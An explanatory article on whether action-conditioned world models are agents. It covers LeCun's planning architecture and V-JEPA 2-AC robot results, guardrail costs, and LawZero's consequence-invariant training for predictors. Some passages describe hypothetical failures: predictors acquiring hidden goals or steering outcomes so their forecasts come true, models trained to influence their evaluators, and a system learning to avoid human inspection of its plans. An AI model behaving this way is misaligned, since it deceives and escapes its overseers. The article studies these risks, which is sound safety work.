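# Whether a model that predicts the consequences of actions is itself an agent

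## The predictor, the planner and the cost module

In machine learning, a world model is a learned model of how an environment changes. An action-conditioned world model takes the environment's present state and a possible action, and forecasts the state that would follow. Engineers combine such a model with software that compares the forecasts for several actions and picks one, so that a robot can reject a bad move without trying it. Researchers disagree about whether the forecasting part is itself an agent, and about whether its training could give it goals.

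In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, traces the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik's 1943 work and to control engineering. Since the 1950s, control engineers have used models to forecast the results of actions, a method called model-predictive control.

In symbols, an action-conditioned predictor ("the predictor" for short) is a function f that returns the next state s' from a state s and an action a:

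s' = f(s, a)

When an action can have several outcomes, the predictor returns the probability of each possible next state s' given the current state s and the action a, written p(s' | s, a). Many predictors represent the state as a compressed summary of sensor data, which omits details that are impossible to forecast and unnecessary for the task, such as the movement of every leaf beside a road when driving.

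*World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists three properties that separate a world model from predictive models in general. Its forecasts depend on the action, its output can serve as its next input to produce a forecast many steps long (a rollout), and something else uses the forecasts to make decisions. The third property depends on what surrounds the model rather than on what it computes. This definition ties the predictor to an agent but leaves open whether the two are the same thing.

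The predictor f outputs a state, not an action, so a machine needs more parts to act. A planner is a procedure that proposes sequences of actions, uses the predictor to forecast the result of each, and picks one. A cost module is a function C(s) that supplies the goal by giving each forecast state a number, where lower is better. A policy is a rule, a = A(s), that maps what the machine observes directly to an action, without using forecasts.

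### LeCun's six modules

LeCun's paper is the best-known plan for putting these parts together. It is a position paper proposing a machine that nobody had yet built, and LeCun expected the details to take many years to work out. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), a shorter account for general readers, divides the design into six modules.

The perception module estimates the current state from sensor signals. The world model, which is the predictor, fills in what the sensors missed and forecasts plausible future states, either as the world would develop by itself or under a proposed series of actions. To represent uncertainty, LeCun gives it an extra input, a latent variable, whose different values yield different forecasts. If a car is approaching a fork in the road, one value yields a forecast that the car turns left and another a forecast that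 it turns right.

The cost module returns a single number, which LeCun calls energy and describes as the agent's level of discomfort. It adds two components:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC is the intrinsic cost, which designers write by hand. For a robot, it might rise with a low battery, an overloaded joint or dangerous heat. LeCun does not want learning to change it, because he fears that this would cause an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviour. TC is the critic, a trainable component that estimates future intrinsic cost from a given state. The design therefore has a second predictor besides the world model, which predicts states, and LeCun places the critic among the parts that set the machine's goals.

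The actor is the planner. It proposes action sequences, searches for the one with the lowest estimated cost and sends commands to the motors. It also contains the policy that the machine uses when it acts without planning. A short-term memory stores past, present and predicted states with their costs, and the critic learns from these records.

The configurator, which LeCun describes as executive control, adjusts the other modules to suit a given task. It also sets the weights on the terms inside the cost module so that the machine pursues different subgoals at different times. LeCun calls the configurator the most mysterious part of his proposal, and he leaves open how it could learn to break a complex task into subgoals.

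### One planning cycle

LeCun calls the planning mode Mode-2, after "System 2", the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's term for slow, deliberate thinking. One episode runs as follows.

1. Perceive: the perception module estimates the current state, s[0].
2. Propose: the actor puts forward a first sequence of actions, a[0] to a[T].
3. Forecast: the world model applies s[t+1] = f(s[t], a[t]) again and again, which gives a sequence of future states.
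4. Score: the cost module rates every forecast state and adds up the ratings.
5. Revise: the actor changes the sequence so as to lower the total, and repeats the forecasting and scoring until it finds no cheaper sequence.
6. Act: the actor sends the first action, or the first few, to the motors, and the cycle begins again from a fresh observation.

The machine plans a long sequence of actions, carries out only the beginning and then plans again, which limits the damage from a poor long-range forecast. In their lecture notes on the design, *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, Dawid and LeCun (2023) compare this cycle to model-predictive control, except that the machine learns its predictor from data. They also distinguish it from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards that come from the environment. In LeCun's design, the cost is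 a known function inside the machine, so the machine can compute the cost of a future state without reaching it.

The revising step is where the goal and the predictor interact. LeCun assumes that all the modules are differentiable, meaning that one can calculate how a small change in any input would alter the final cost. The actor uses that calculation to adjust each action to lower the cost. (When the possible actions are few and discrete, it can search through them instead.) The calculation runs backwards through the predictor, but planning changes only the actions, not the predictor's parameters.

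LeCun adds that the same signal can be used for learning as well as planning, and he lists the world model among the modules it passes through. If someone used that signal to adjust the predictor's parameters, the cost would start to shape the forecasts. But he proposes training the world model on a different signal, the difference between what the predictor forecast and what then happened.

### A robot in a corridor

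For example, a robot stands at position 5 in a corridor with positions numbered 0 to 10, and it can step left or right. From position s, its predictor gives f(s, right) = s + 1 and f(s, left) = s − 1, except that a step into an end wall leaves the robot where it is. If the wheels slipped one time in ten, the predictor would instead give p(6 | 5, right) = 0.9 and p(5 | 5, right) = 0.1. The version without slipping is enough for most purposes.

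Suppose the cost is |s − 8|, the distance from position 8, and the planner looks three steps ahead. There are eight possible three-step sequences. Four of them appear here, each with its total cost under |s − 8| and under a different goal, |s − 2|.

| Proposed actions | Forecast positions | Total distance from 8 | Total distance from 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| right, right, right | 6, 7, 8 | 2 + 1 + 0 = 3 | 4 + 5 + 6 = 15 |
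| right, left, right | 6, 5, 6 | 2 + 3 + 2 = 7 | 4 + 3 + 4 = 11 |
| left, right, left | 4, 5, 4 | 4 + 3 + 4 = 11 | 2 + 3 + 2 = 7 |
| left, left, left | 4, 3, 2 | 4 + 5 + 6 = 15 | 2 + 1 + 0 = 3 |

With cost |s − 8|, the planner picks three steps right, and with cost |s − 2| it picks three steps left. The predictor and the positions it forecasts are the same under both goals, so an engineer who inspected only the predictor could not tell which way the robot would go. Zidan and colleagues note more generally that one can in principle pair a learned world model with new goals or planners and keep what it has learned about the environment, while a policy is usually tied more closely to the reward that shaped it.

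In LeCun's full design, unlike in the corridor example, the configurator also adjusts the world model. In the slides for his April 2022 talk, *A Path Towards Human-Level AI*, the machine has one world model, which the configurator sets up for the task at hand. The longer paper suggests a generic model with a small portion of its parameters open to adjustment. The predictor might then differ slightly between the trip to 8 and the trip to 2. LeCun's reason is that a predictor has limited capacity, and the details worth forecasting depend on the task. Choosing which details to forecast is different from biasing the forecasts towards a desired result, but it does let information about the task into the predictor. The predictor is therefore strictly identical for both trips only in the corridor example.

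LeCun also describes a reactive mode, Mode-1, in which the perception module estimates the state, the policy returns an action and the machine acts without using the world model or the cost module to choose. This is faster than planning, which ties up the single world model on one task, and several policies can run at the same time. LeCun proposes having the machine plan many times, then training the policy until its output matches the actions that the planner found.

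In the corridor, a robot that had planned its way to position 8 often enough would end up with a reactive rule such as "step right if below 8, otherwise step left". If an engineer then changes the cost to |s − 2|, the planning robot turns round at once, while the reactive robot keeps walking right until someone retrains it. Training has copied the goal from the cost module into the policy, where no line of code specifies it. The predictor supplied the forecasts for that training but was not changed by it. Whether training could leave something similar inside a predictor is harder to answer and depends partly on where the training data come from.

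### Fixed-data and closed-loop training

In fixed-data training, the predictor learns from a dataset recorded before training begins, so its outputs cannot alter the data. For example, someone might record a thousand steps of the corridor robot, with each direction picked by coin toss, and store each step as a triple of position, action and next position. Training then adjusts f to reduce the error between f(s, a) and the recorded s'. If the predictor forecasts 7 for a step right from 5, the recorded next position is still 6, and the forecast counts as wrong.

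Zidan and colleagues call this approach offline learning and associate it with medicine, driving and industrial control, where letting a half-trained system experiment could hurt people. A recent example is Meta's V-JEPA 2-AC, a predictor for robot arms whose action-conditioned stage used under 62 hours of recorded robot video. The weakness of the approach is that the predictor may be wrong about situations the recordings leave out. A planner that searches hard for a low cost may then settle on a sequence of actions that looks excellent only because of the predictor's error, a failure that specialists call model exploitation. The planner searches for the favourable outcome and the predictor only makes an ordinary mistake, although the result can look like scheming by the predictor.

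In closed-loop training, the predictor's forecasts influence which actions the machine takes, and the results of those actions become new training data. Zidan and colleagues use the term online model-based reinforcement learning for systems that alternate between gathering experience, updating the predictor and using it to behave better. They cite DayDreamer, a system with which a four-legged robot learned to walk entirely from practice in the real world.

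A single prediction error in the corridor shows what difference this makes. Suppose the predictor's only error is to forecast that a step right from 5 leads to 3. The cost is |s − 8|, and the planner looks one step ahead. At 5, a step right seems to lead to 3 (cost 5) and a step left to 4 (cost 4), so the robot steps left. At 4 the forecasts are correct, and the robot steps right, back to 5. It repeats these two moves forever, and because the predictor is accurate about both, its measured error on the new data is zero. Because of the error, the robot never steps right from 5, which is the only observation that would correct the predictor. The coin-toss dataset would have revealed the mistake within a few dozen records.

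This example involves no goal. The predictor already had the error and the loop preserved it, but the predictor did not acquire the error because of what it would bring about. The example still contains a causal path from a forecast, through an action, to the predictor's own later score. Arguments that training could teach a predictor to steer events usually start from this path, which is absent in training on fixed data.

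Practical systems mix the two. In Meta AI's account, the world model learns largely by passive observation and less often by interaction. LeCun's reactive mode includes an optional update in which the world model forecasts the next state and corrects itself once the real one is observed. His paper also ranks ways of gathering data by how much the machine does, from watching a video stream, through pointing its own sensors, to acting on the world and observing what follows. He suggests building curiosity into the intrinsic cost so that the machine seeks out situations its world model forecasts badly, which is one remedy for the robot stuck between 4 and 5. He treats it as an open question how far passive observation can go before a machine has to act for itself.

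*Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey that has not yet been peer reviewed, goes further and treats the loop as a mark of progress. At the highest of its three levels of capability, a system collects new evidence on its own initiative and revises its world model when forecasts fail. If the field moves in that direction, results that hold only for fixed data will apply to a shrinking share of the systems people build.

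### Three questions and four views

People who ask whether a world model is an agent may be asking any of three questions, and answering one does not settle the others.

- Is the predictor an agent as built, before anyone considers what training might have added?
- Can training make the predictor into an agent, even though its designers specified no goal for it?
- Is the assembled system, with its planner and cost module, an agent?

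The complete corridor robot is the easiest case. Agency is commonly understood as goal-directedness, and a system is goal-directed if it produces its outputs because of the outcomes they bring about, and would change its outputs if those outcomes changed. The robot meets this definition. It steps right because that leads towards 8, and if the corridor were rearranged so that stepping left led there, it would step left, provided its predictor was up to date. LeCun calls the whole architecture an autonomous intelligent agent, but the predictor isn't an agent just because it is part of one.

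Chu and colleagues distinguish the predictor as built from an agent in the way most engineers would. A world model learns how states follow from states and actions, while an agent selects actions based on an objective and what it observes. The function f(s, a) = s + 1 takes no objective as input and outputs no action. But this describes only what the designers wrote down. A large neural network trained to compute f may arrive at its forecasts by internal steps that nobody specified, and we can learn little about those steps from a description of its inputs and outputs. The question about training therefore stays open even for someone who is certain about the other two.

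There are four competing views on whether a predictor is itself an agent. LeCun's architecture reflects the view that only the cost module and the planner contain goals, so a predictor has none however accurate it becomes. The research non-profit LawZero holds that a predictor stays free of goals provided that training never favours one predictor over another for the effects its predictions have once people use it. LawZero calls this consequence-invariant training. Others argue that goals can form inside an accurate predictor, because training may create a search process within the network whose target nobody chose. Still others hold that the predictor's own status matters less than it seems, since a few lines of code that request forecasts and take the action with the best one would turn it into an agent.

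## The view that goals live only in the cost module and the planner

LeCun holds that a predictor has no goals because forecasting an outcome does not involve preferring it. Model-based reinforcement learning usually also separates the two.

In the lecture slides *World Models: Enabling the next AI revolution*, LeCun (2026) keeps the contrast between reacting and planning from his 2022 paper. He places agents based on large language models on the reactive side and favours planning. He also calls an action-conditioned world model a causal model, meaning that it predicts the outcome of an intervention. Something else has to choose the intervention. According to Brown University (2026), where he gave the lecture, LeCun is now executive chairman of AMI Labs, a start-up that builds planning systems.

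### Describing and choosing

Chu and colleagues call the world model descriptive, because it approximates how states change under actions, and the planner normative, because it chooses actions to optimise an objective. In the corridor, whether a step right from 5 leads to 6 doesn't depend on what anyone wants, but "step right" is good advice only for someone who wants to be further right.

The planner queries the world model, which predicts what would happen, so either can exist without the other. Chu and colleagues give the example of a weather emulator, which can simulate many steps ahead without a planner. They argue that the distinction holds even for the Dreamer family of systems, which train a predictor and a policy together, because the two still do different jobs.

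Proponents of this view also give practical reasons for keeping the predictor separate from the cost module and the planner. Engineers who combine them cannot tell where a failure began and cannot use one predictor with many planners. If a robot drops a cup, the predictor may have been wrong about the grip, the cost module may have had no penalty for dropping it, or the planner may never have tried a better movement, and each fault needs a different repair.

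In *Search or Scoring?*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied this kind of diagnosis to planners that use DINO-WM, a predictor LeCun helped design, and to similar systems. For each failed task, they took a sequence of actions known to work and scored its predicted result with the planner's own cost. If that sequence scored better than everything the planner had tried, the search was at fault. Otherwise the scoring was at fault, because it ranked a bad plan at least as high as a good one.

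In PushT, a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block into place, the search caused 17 of DINO-WM's 20 failures. In Metaworld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, the known solution never scored better than the planner's candidates. Jia and colleagues then applied the same cost to the actual outcome of each action instead of the forecast. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the cost separated successes from failures at 0.94 using actual outcomes and at 0.54 using forecasts. The cost module was measuring the right thing, but the predictor's forecasts were inaccurate.

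This is a good reason to build the parts separately, since a single network that mapped images to actions would have produced no forecasts to check. But "descriptive" refers to the job engineers give the predictor. A network can do that job well or badly, and we can't infer from the word what happens inside it.

### V-JEPA 2-AC

The main demonstration of LeCun's view on real robots is V-JEPA 2-AC, which Assran, Bardes and colleagues, including LeCun, built at Meta and described in *V-JEPA 2* (2025). They trained it in two stages. The first produced an encoder, a network that turns a video frame into a compressed summary. The encoder learned from more than a million hours of internet video by predicting the summaries of hidden patches. This stage used no robot actions.

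In the second stage, the team froze the encoder and trained a predictor with about 300 million parameters on top of it. They used four-second clips from the 62 hours of robot video mentioned earlier, which came from Droid, a dataset of people remotely controlling a Franka robot arm. Seven numbers describe the arm's state in each frame: three for position, three for orientation and one for the gripper. An action is the change in those numbers from one frame to the next. The team used no rewards and no labels for what the operator was attempting or whether the attempt succeeded, and the clips include both failures and successes.

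Training gave the predictor each operator's action as an input, and the predictor had to forecast what the camera would show next. It never had to predict the actions themselves, so there is less reason to worry that it learned the operators' goals.

z is the summary of the current frame, s is the arm's state, a is the action and P is the predictor. The double bars stand for the total absolute difference between two summaries.

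training error = ‖P(a, s, z) − z_next‖

planning cost = ‖P(a, s, z) − z_goal‖

The training error compares the forecast with the summary of the actual next frame, z_next. The team added a similar term for forecasts two steps ahead. The planning cost compares the forecast with the summary of a goal image, z_goal, which shows the desired result. The two formulas look almost the same, but training adjusts the predictor's parameters and does not use the goal image, while planning adjusts only the action.

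The planner searches for a good action with the cross-entropy method. It draws 800 actions at random from a bell curve, uses the predictor to forecast each result, keeps the few whose results come closest to the goal image and moves the bell curve towards them. After ten rounds, the arm carries out the chosen action and the process starts again with a new camera frame. Each action took 16 seconds to plan on one graphics card. The team limited each movement to about 13 centimetres because larger ones were rare in the training data.

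The researchers tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that do not appear in Droid, without training it further. They compared it with Octo, a policy that takes a camera image and a goal image and outputs an action directly. They had trained Octo further on the whole Droid dataset. Each laboratory ran ten trials of each task. The table gives the average success rates.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
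|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

People supplied more of the plan than these figures suggest. For picking and placing, the researchers gave the system three goal images in order (object grasped, object near its destination, object in place) and switched between them after a fixed number of steps. That may be why it did better on this task than on grasping alone. They also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked, because the predictor has to infer the direction of movement from the picture. Still, the trials show that a predictor trained without reward can guide purposeful behaviour when combined with a planner and a goal image.

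### Later systems

Predictors of this kind developed quickly in 2026. In January, *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) called earlier planning results promising but limited. *LeWorldModel* (2026), a predictor that LeCun presented in his Brown lecture, followed in March. It has only 15 million parameters, learns from raw pixels without a separately trained encoder, and plans up to 48 times faster than predictors built on large pre-trained encoders. *CriticJEPA* (2026) cites three papers from 2026 that LeCun co-wrote on planning with predictors, two of them about planning at several levels of detail.

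The largest successor, *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026), comes from Meta, without LeCun as an author. The team trained predictors with between 22 million and 8 billion parameters on 23 datasets from 12 kinds of robot, including 6,692 hours of video with recorded actions. As with V-JEPA 2-AC, the encoder stayed frozen and training penalised only forecast error, but the planner received one picture of the final state and no intermediate goals. On a real Franka arm, the largest model succeeded in 67% of grasping trials, 50% of lifting trials and 27% of pick-and-place trials.

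The researchers also tested π0.5, a policy that follows written instructions, which scored 53% on picking and placing but 5% on grasping and 0% on lifting. They suggest that words such as "lift" were too rare in the data used to train it for this robot. A policy learns particular tasks, so it does badly on those missing from its training, whereas a planner can take a picture of a raised object as its goal even if nobody labelled a clip "lift". Zholus and colleagues warn that the comparison is only for context, since the systems differ in training and in how they receive goals.

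Another of their findings complicates the idea that the predictor only provides information. The team kept the goal and the planner's settings the same across model sizes, yet the robot's behaviour changed. With models of 2 billion parameters or more, it kept its gripper closed after grasping an object. With smaller models, whose forecasts were worse, it often opened the gripper by accident and dropped the object. A predictor therefore has a large influence on what a robot does, even when it has no influence on the robot's goal.

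### Where LeCun places safety

If goals live in the cost module, safety naturally belongs there too. In LeCun's 2026 slides, the machine searches for actions that accomplish a task "subject to safety guardrails". A guardrail is an extra cost on states that the designers want to avoid. In his diagram of multi-step planning, the task cost applies only to the final forecast state, while guardrail costs apply to the states along the way. A plan that ends well but passes through a dangerous state therefore scores badly. When the machine plans at several levels of detail, each level has its own guardrails.

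LeCun has made strong safety claims for this arrangement. While at Meta, he gave a Paris talk, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, in which he called for systems that are "controllable and safe by design" and contrasted them with language models, which depend on fine-tuning (further training that adjusts a model's behaviour). A guardrail cost applies every time the machine makes a plan, whereas fine-tuning happens before a model is used in a new situation. AMI Labs' launch text, which Conffab reposted, names industrial process control, robotics and healthcare as fields where safety matters and where the company wants its systems used.

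The corridor robot can have a guardrail too. Suppose the floor at position 7 is wet, and an engineer adds a cost of 100 to any forecast state at that position. The robot starts at position 5, and its goal is still position 8. The plan "right, right, right" now has a cost of 103 instead of 3, and the lowest-cost three-step plan is "right, left, right", with a cost of 7. The robot moves back and forth between positions 5 and 6 and never crosses the wet floor. The new rule takes effect at once, and the predictor doesn't need retraining.

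But the guardrail scores forecasts, so it can fail when they are wrong. If the predictor wrongly forecast that a step right from 6 leads to 8, no forecast state would be at 7, and the robot would walk onto the wet floor. In the Metaworld result, a cost that worked well on real outcomes was close to useless on forecasts.

The compressed state can also leave out information that the cost module needs. If it recorded the robot's position but not whether the floor was wet, no cost on that state could keep the robot off wet floors in general. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) identifies this type of failure in encoders and calls it physical representation laziness. The encoder passes the usual check that its summaries have not all become identical, yet it omits physical facts that planning needs. Supervising the encoder with physical information during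 training improved both forecasts and the planner's success.

### The objection that this only moves the problem

A critic can accept that the cost module holds the goal and still object that LeCun has just moved the alignment problem, the problem of making an AI system pursue what people want, into that module. Somebody still has to write what people want as a cost. The cost for reaching a position in a corridor can be written in one line, but the cost for "Do not injure anyone" requires a function that can recognise an injury in a compressed summary of video.

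Readers of LeCun's 2022 paper raised this objection soon after it appeared. The forum post *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* notes that LeCun calls for guardrail terms but does not say what they would be or how the configurator would learn to adjust them. One commenter complained that the paper has people specify the machine's basic drives directly but does not discuss how hard it is to specify human values. Another asked how a cost could reliably refer to humans inside a learned model whose internal variables are hard to interpret and may change.

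LeCun wants designers to write the intrinsic cost by hand, but a function that recognises people or injuries would almost certainly have to be learned from examples. The designers could freeze it after training, though it would still have the errors and blind spots of any learned component.

Other forum users, not LeCun, wrote the replies in the discussion. One user reads him as aiming for a series of safeguards that let people recover when a machine behaves badly, not for a complete statement of human values. On this reading, engineers would improve the safeguards with experience. Another points out that designers choose the drives and the training data, so it is too early to call the problem impossible.

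The post's author adds that a planner records what it expects to happen, so people could inspect a plan before the machine carries it out and reject any that would lead to a catastrophe. The author concedes that a powerful enough system might learn to predict and avoid these checks, and commenters doubted that anyone could easily read the forecasts.

I don't think any of these replies solves the problem, but they make a reasonable case that an explicit cost function is easier to inspect and correct than a goal spread through a policy.

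The objection that LeCun has moved the whole difficulty into the cost module also leaves his claim about predictors intact, because it grants that the predictor does not contain the difficulty. The post does raise one doubt that applies to the predictor, which is that the benefits depend on the world model and actor staying clearly separate throughout training. LeCun assumes this separation but does not defend it. His own slides advise researchers to abandon reinforcement learning, but allow them to use it to adjust the world model or the critic when a plan fails to produce the predicted outcome.

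### What swapping goals can and cannot show

V-JEPA 2-AC used the same frozen parameters for every goal image. One could argue that a predictor that works equally well for any goal can have no goal of its own.

This view is partly right. When the researchers replaced a picture of a grasped cup with a picture of a box in a new place, the arm did something different, so the predictor did not fix the system's goal. Swapping goals also limits how strong any hidden preference in the predictor could be, because if its forecasts heavily favoured one outcome, the planner would keep failing at goals that conflict with that outcome.

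The fact that a predictive model can serve interchangeable goals does not imply that it has no goals of its own. A weather forecaster serves farmers who want rain and holidaymakers who want sun, and she also has wants of her own. These do not show in her forecasts, or not enough for her customers to notice.

A predictor's forecasts could also contain a small bias that goal-swapping misses. Suppose the corridor predictor is accurate about steps to the left but slightly overstates every step to the right, forecasting 6.1 instead of 6 from position 5. The planner looks one step ahead, and the robot stops when it reaches its goal.

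| Goal | Forecast cost of a step right | Forecast cost of a step left | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach 8 | 1.9 | 4 | right |
| Reach 2 | 4.1 | 2 | left |
| Reach whichever of 2 and 8 is nearer | 1.9 | 2 | right |

The robot takes the shortest route to its goal, whether that is 8 or 2, so the predictor passes the swapping test. With the third goal, both directions are equally good. An accurate predictor would produce a tie, and a planner that broke ties by coin toss would go right about half the time. With the biased predictor, the robot goes right every time.

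Jia and colleagues supply the formula that explains this. They write the cost of an action a, as the planner computes it, as

c(a) = c_real(a) + ε(a)

where c_real(a) is the cost of what would really happen and ε(a) is the part that comes from forecast error. An error that is the same for every action changes no choice. An error that varies between actions changes the choice only if it outweighs the real difference in cost. The goals 8 and 2 pull the robot in opposite directions, and the real difference between the two steps is 2, so an error of 0.1 has no effect. To find a small bias, a tester would need goals for which the best actions are nearly tied.

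Success rates are a coarse measure for this purpose. Assran and colleagues plotted the planning cost for one reaching task in which the correct movement was about 10 centimetres, and the lowest cost fell at about 5 centimetres. Despite this error, the arm could still get there by planning again after each step. In the reaching trials, it came within 4 centimetres of its goal and had a 100% success rate.

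*WorldFailBench* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It compares the real outcomes of robot policies with the predictions of seven world models, and finds that a model can accurately predict how often policies succeed and still be wrong about how they fail. The models' average errors in predicting how often particular kinds of failure occur ranged from 15.9 to 33.5 percentage points.

None of these errors is evidence of a goal. The corridor predictor might overstate steps to the right because of a faulty wheel sensor, and it would then keep doing so wherever the doors were. A goal-directed bias would change when different actions led to the favoured outcome. If someone moved the favoured door to the left and the predictor began to overstate steps to the left, the faulty sensor would no longer explain the error.

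The training error gives LeCun's side a better argument than goal-swapping does. Training on recorded steps counts a forecast of 6.1 as a mistake and adjusts the model away from it, whatever produced it. This correction is weak where the recordings are sparse or noisy. Droid's operators, for example, presumably closed the gripper mostly when it was well placed, so a predictor could overestimate how well closing it elsewhere would work without adding much to its training error.

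## The view that a predictor stays goal-free if training ignores what its predictions cause

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and LawZero's scientific director, agrees with LeCun that forecasting an outcome does not involve preferring it. But he thinks a network can pick up goals nobody specified, and that a predictor stays free of them only if its training meets certain conditions.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, distinguish honestly predicting agents and consequences from making predictions to influence what happens. An honest predictor can forecast that a fraudster will lie, or that publishing its own forecast will move a market, without favouring either result. They see implicit agency as the danger and trace it to how developers train today's language models. The models first learn to imitate text that people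 wrote in pursuit of their own aims. Developers then reward the answers that human evaluators prefer, so a model that influences its evaluators does better in training.

### The three pillars of agency

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) divides Scientist AI, the system LawZero proposes, into a world model and an inference machine. "World model" here means a generator of theories that explain the data, not a function of a state and an action. The inference machine uses these theories to answer questions with probabilities.

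*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar division between a generator, which proposes hypotheses and arguments, and an estimator, which estimates their probability. Only the estimator has to be neutral, because it checks whatever the generator produces, including misleading or self-serving arguments. The paper's argument depends on a definition of agency with three "pillars".

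- Affordances are the actions open to a system. A scale can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code.
- Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer some outcomes to others and to favour behaviour that leads to them.
- Intelligence is the ability to learn, remember and reason.

Intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness are all matters of degree, and a system is an agent to the extent that it has a high degree of all three. LawZero wants to raise intelligence while keeping affordances and goal-directedness low. The corridor predictor has very little intelligence and only one affordance, which is returning a position.

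Fornasiere and colleagues define goal-directedness as breaking a symmetry, which means preferring one outcome to another when all else is equal. A chess engine is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. An image classifier that learns only to match its observations has no goal, but they say a classifier trained with double weight on one class does have a preference.

A predictor's bias toward certain outputs need not depend on the outcomes those outputs cause. If engineers gave collisions double weight in training, a robot's predictor would forecast too many of them. It would keep doing so even if its warnings began to cause collisions, so its bias would be toward predicting collisions rather than bringing them about.

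### Questions about actions

In the July 2026 revision of *Safety from Honesty*, the neutral component is a predictor, Q. It takes a statement y and a context x and returns Q(y | x), the probability that y is true given x. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a plain-language account, uses the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, with an output of 0.05. Training pushes Q towards what statisticians call a Bayesian posterior:

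P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n)

P_0 is the prior, which spreads initial belief broadly over possible causal models of the world. D_n is a fixed dataset of n observations, and P_n is the belief that results from weighting each model by how well it explains them. LawZero calls a predictor "honest" if it is close to P_n, so an honest predictor can be mistaken if limited data make P_n wrong.

The corridor predictor's task fits this form. Here y is "the robot will be at 6" and x is "the robot is at 5" together with do(step right). The do marks an intervention, an action set from outside. It matters because an action that someone chose carries information about why they chose it. Suppose the floor is wet half the time, the wheels slip on 10% of steps on a dry floor and 50% on a wet one, and the operator who recorded the data stepped right only when the floor was dry. Then

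p(slip | right) = 0.1

p(slip | do(right)) = 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.3

A predictor that had learned only the first number would mislead a planner that steps right without checking the floor.

Bengio and colleagues apply the same notation to the predictor's own output. Releasing a forecast is an action, so Q must be able to estimate the probability of a bank run given do(publish a forecast of 70%). Such an intervention may change Q's estimates about the future but must not change those about the past, and no training signal may pass back through the released forecast into Q. In March, Fornasiere and colleagues called answering such questions accurately an open problem. The July paper suggests training on examples from small causal models and from toy settings where forecasts affect outcomes.

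### Separating facts from claims

LawZero wants to train Q on much the same human writing that language models learn from, and that writing is full of goals and falsehoods. LawZero's remedy is contextualisation, which rewrites every record as either a factual observation or a communication act. A factual observation records a direct measurement, the output of a computer program or a proven statement. Anything doubtful is rewritten as a communication act, which records that a named source said it, with the place and date.

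For example, the Flat Earth Society's website stated in 2025 that the Earth accelerates upwards at 9.8 m/s². The claim is false, but a record that the website made it is true. Fornasiere and colleagues point out that if flat-Earth text flooded the internet, an ordinary language model would become more likely to repeat the claim. A predictor trained on text rewritten as records of who said what would instead learn more about the people who make the claim.

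With rewriting alone, Q would still predict what people say. So whenever a record reports that someone asserted X, a companion network called the Explainer has to propose "X is true" as a possible hidden cause, and Q has to give that cause a probability. Bengio and colleagues expect facts to be favored as explanations because a single fact can account for many records. For example, the hypothesis that a compound is toxic can explain a laboratory report, a warning label and a newspaper story in another language. A user who asks about X in the factual form should then get Q's estimate of whether X is true, instead of the reply a person would give.

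A robot's predictor needs little of this machinery, because camera frames and joint angles are direct measurements. For robots, the most important part of LawZero's proposal is its requirement that training ignore what the predictions cause.

### Training without regard to consequences

A predictor can make its forecasts accurate by influencing the outcome, not only by knowing more about it. LawZero gives the example of a footballer playing for Brazil in the World Cup who predicts that Brazil will lose, then plays badly to make his forecast come true. Training might reward a predictor for doing the same if its forecasts can change the outcomes they are checked against.

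Consequence-invariant training is meant to remove that reward. Bengio and colleagues require that developers never favour a predictor because of what its answers cause, whether they observe the effects, predict them or want them. This applies to the training objective, the rule for updating the network and the choice of which version to keep.

Even when every training step uses fixed data, choosing which predictor to keep can select for what its forecasts cause, and this is easy to overlook. Suppose a company trains ten corridor predictors on fixed data, runs each in a robot for a week and keeps the one with the smallest error that week. Nine are slightly inaccurate everywhere. The tenth has the single error that traps the robot between positions 4 and 5, where all its forecasts are correct. It therefore records no error, and the company keeps it because of where its forecasts led the robot.

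Training also has to ignore effects that predictions have only within a model. In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) warned that cutting off real interaction is not enough. If training took account of how biased forecasts might reduce later errors, it could reward the bias before anyone deployed the system.

Q can still answer questions about consequences. Developers may penalise Q for wrongly forecasting a flood, but not for a flood that its forecast led to.

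LawZero has also become more careful about what it claims the requirement achieves. An earlier version of *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* stated that such a predictor "has no stake" in the outcomes it brings about, while the July revision states that it "is given no stake". The new wording describes the training and leaves open whether a network might acquire a stake by accident.

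### Reshuffling the future

Bengio and colleagues formalize the requirement by reshuffling all the ways the world could go. A permitted reshuffle, σ, sends each possible world to one with the same past, never sends two worlds to the same world, and preserves the prior probability of every event. If tomorrow's fair coin toss is independent of the past, one such reshuffle swaps heads and tails.

They then define invariance for a predictor, for a training objective J and for a training process ν:

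Q(σy | σx) = Q(y | x)

J(σQ) = J(Q)

ν(σQ_t | σQ_{t−1}) = ν(Q_t | Q_{t−1})

Here σQ is the predictor that answers each question as Q would answer its reshuffled version, J measures a predictor's distance from P_n, and ν gives the probability that one training step turns Q_{t−1} into Q_t. LawZero requires the objective and the training process to be invariant, but not the predictor at every stage. A randomly initialised network would almost certainly not be invariant, because its errors are uneven.

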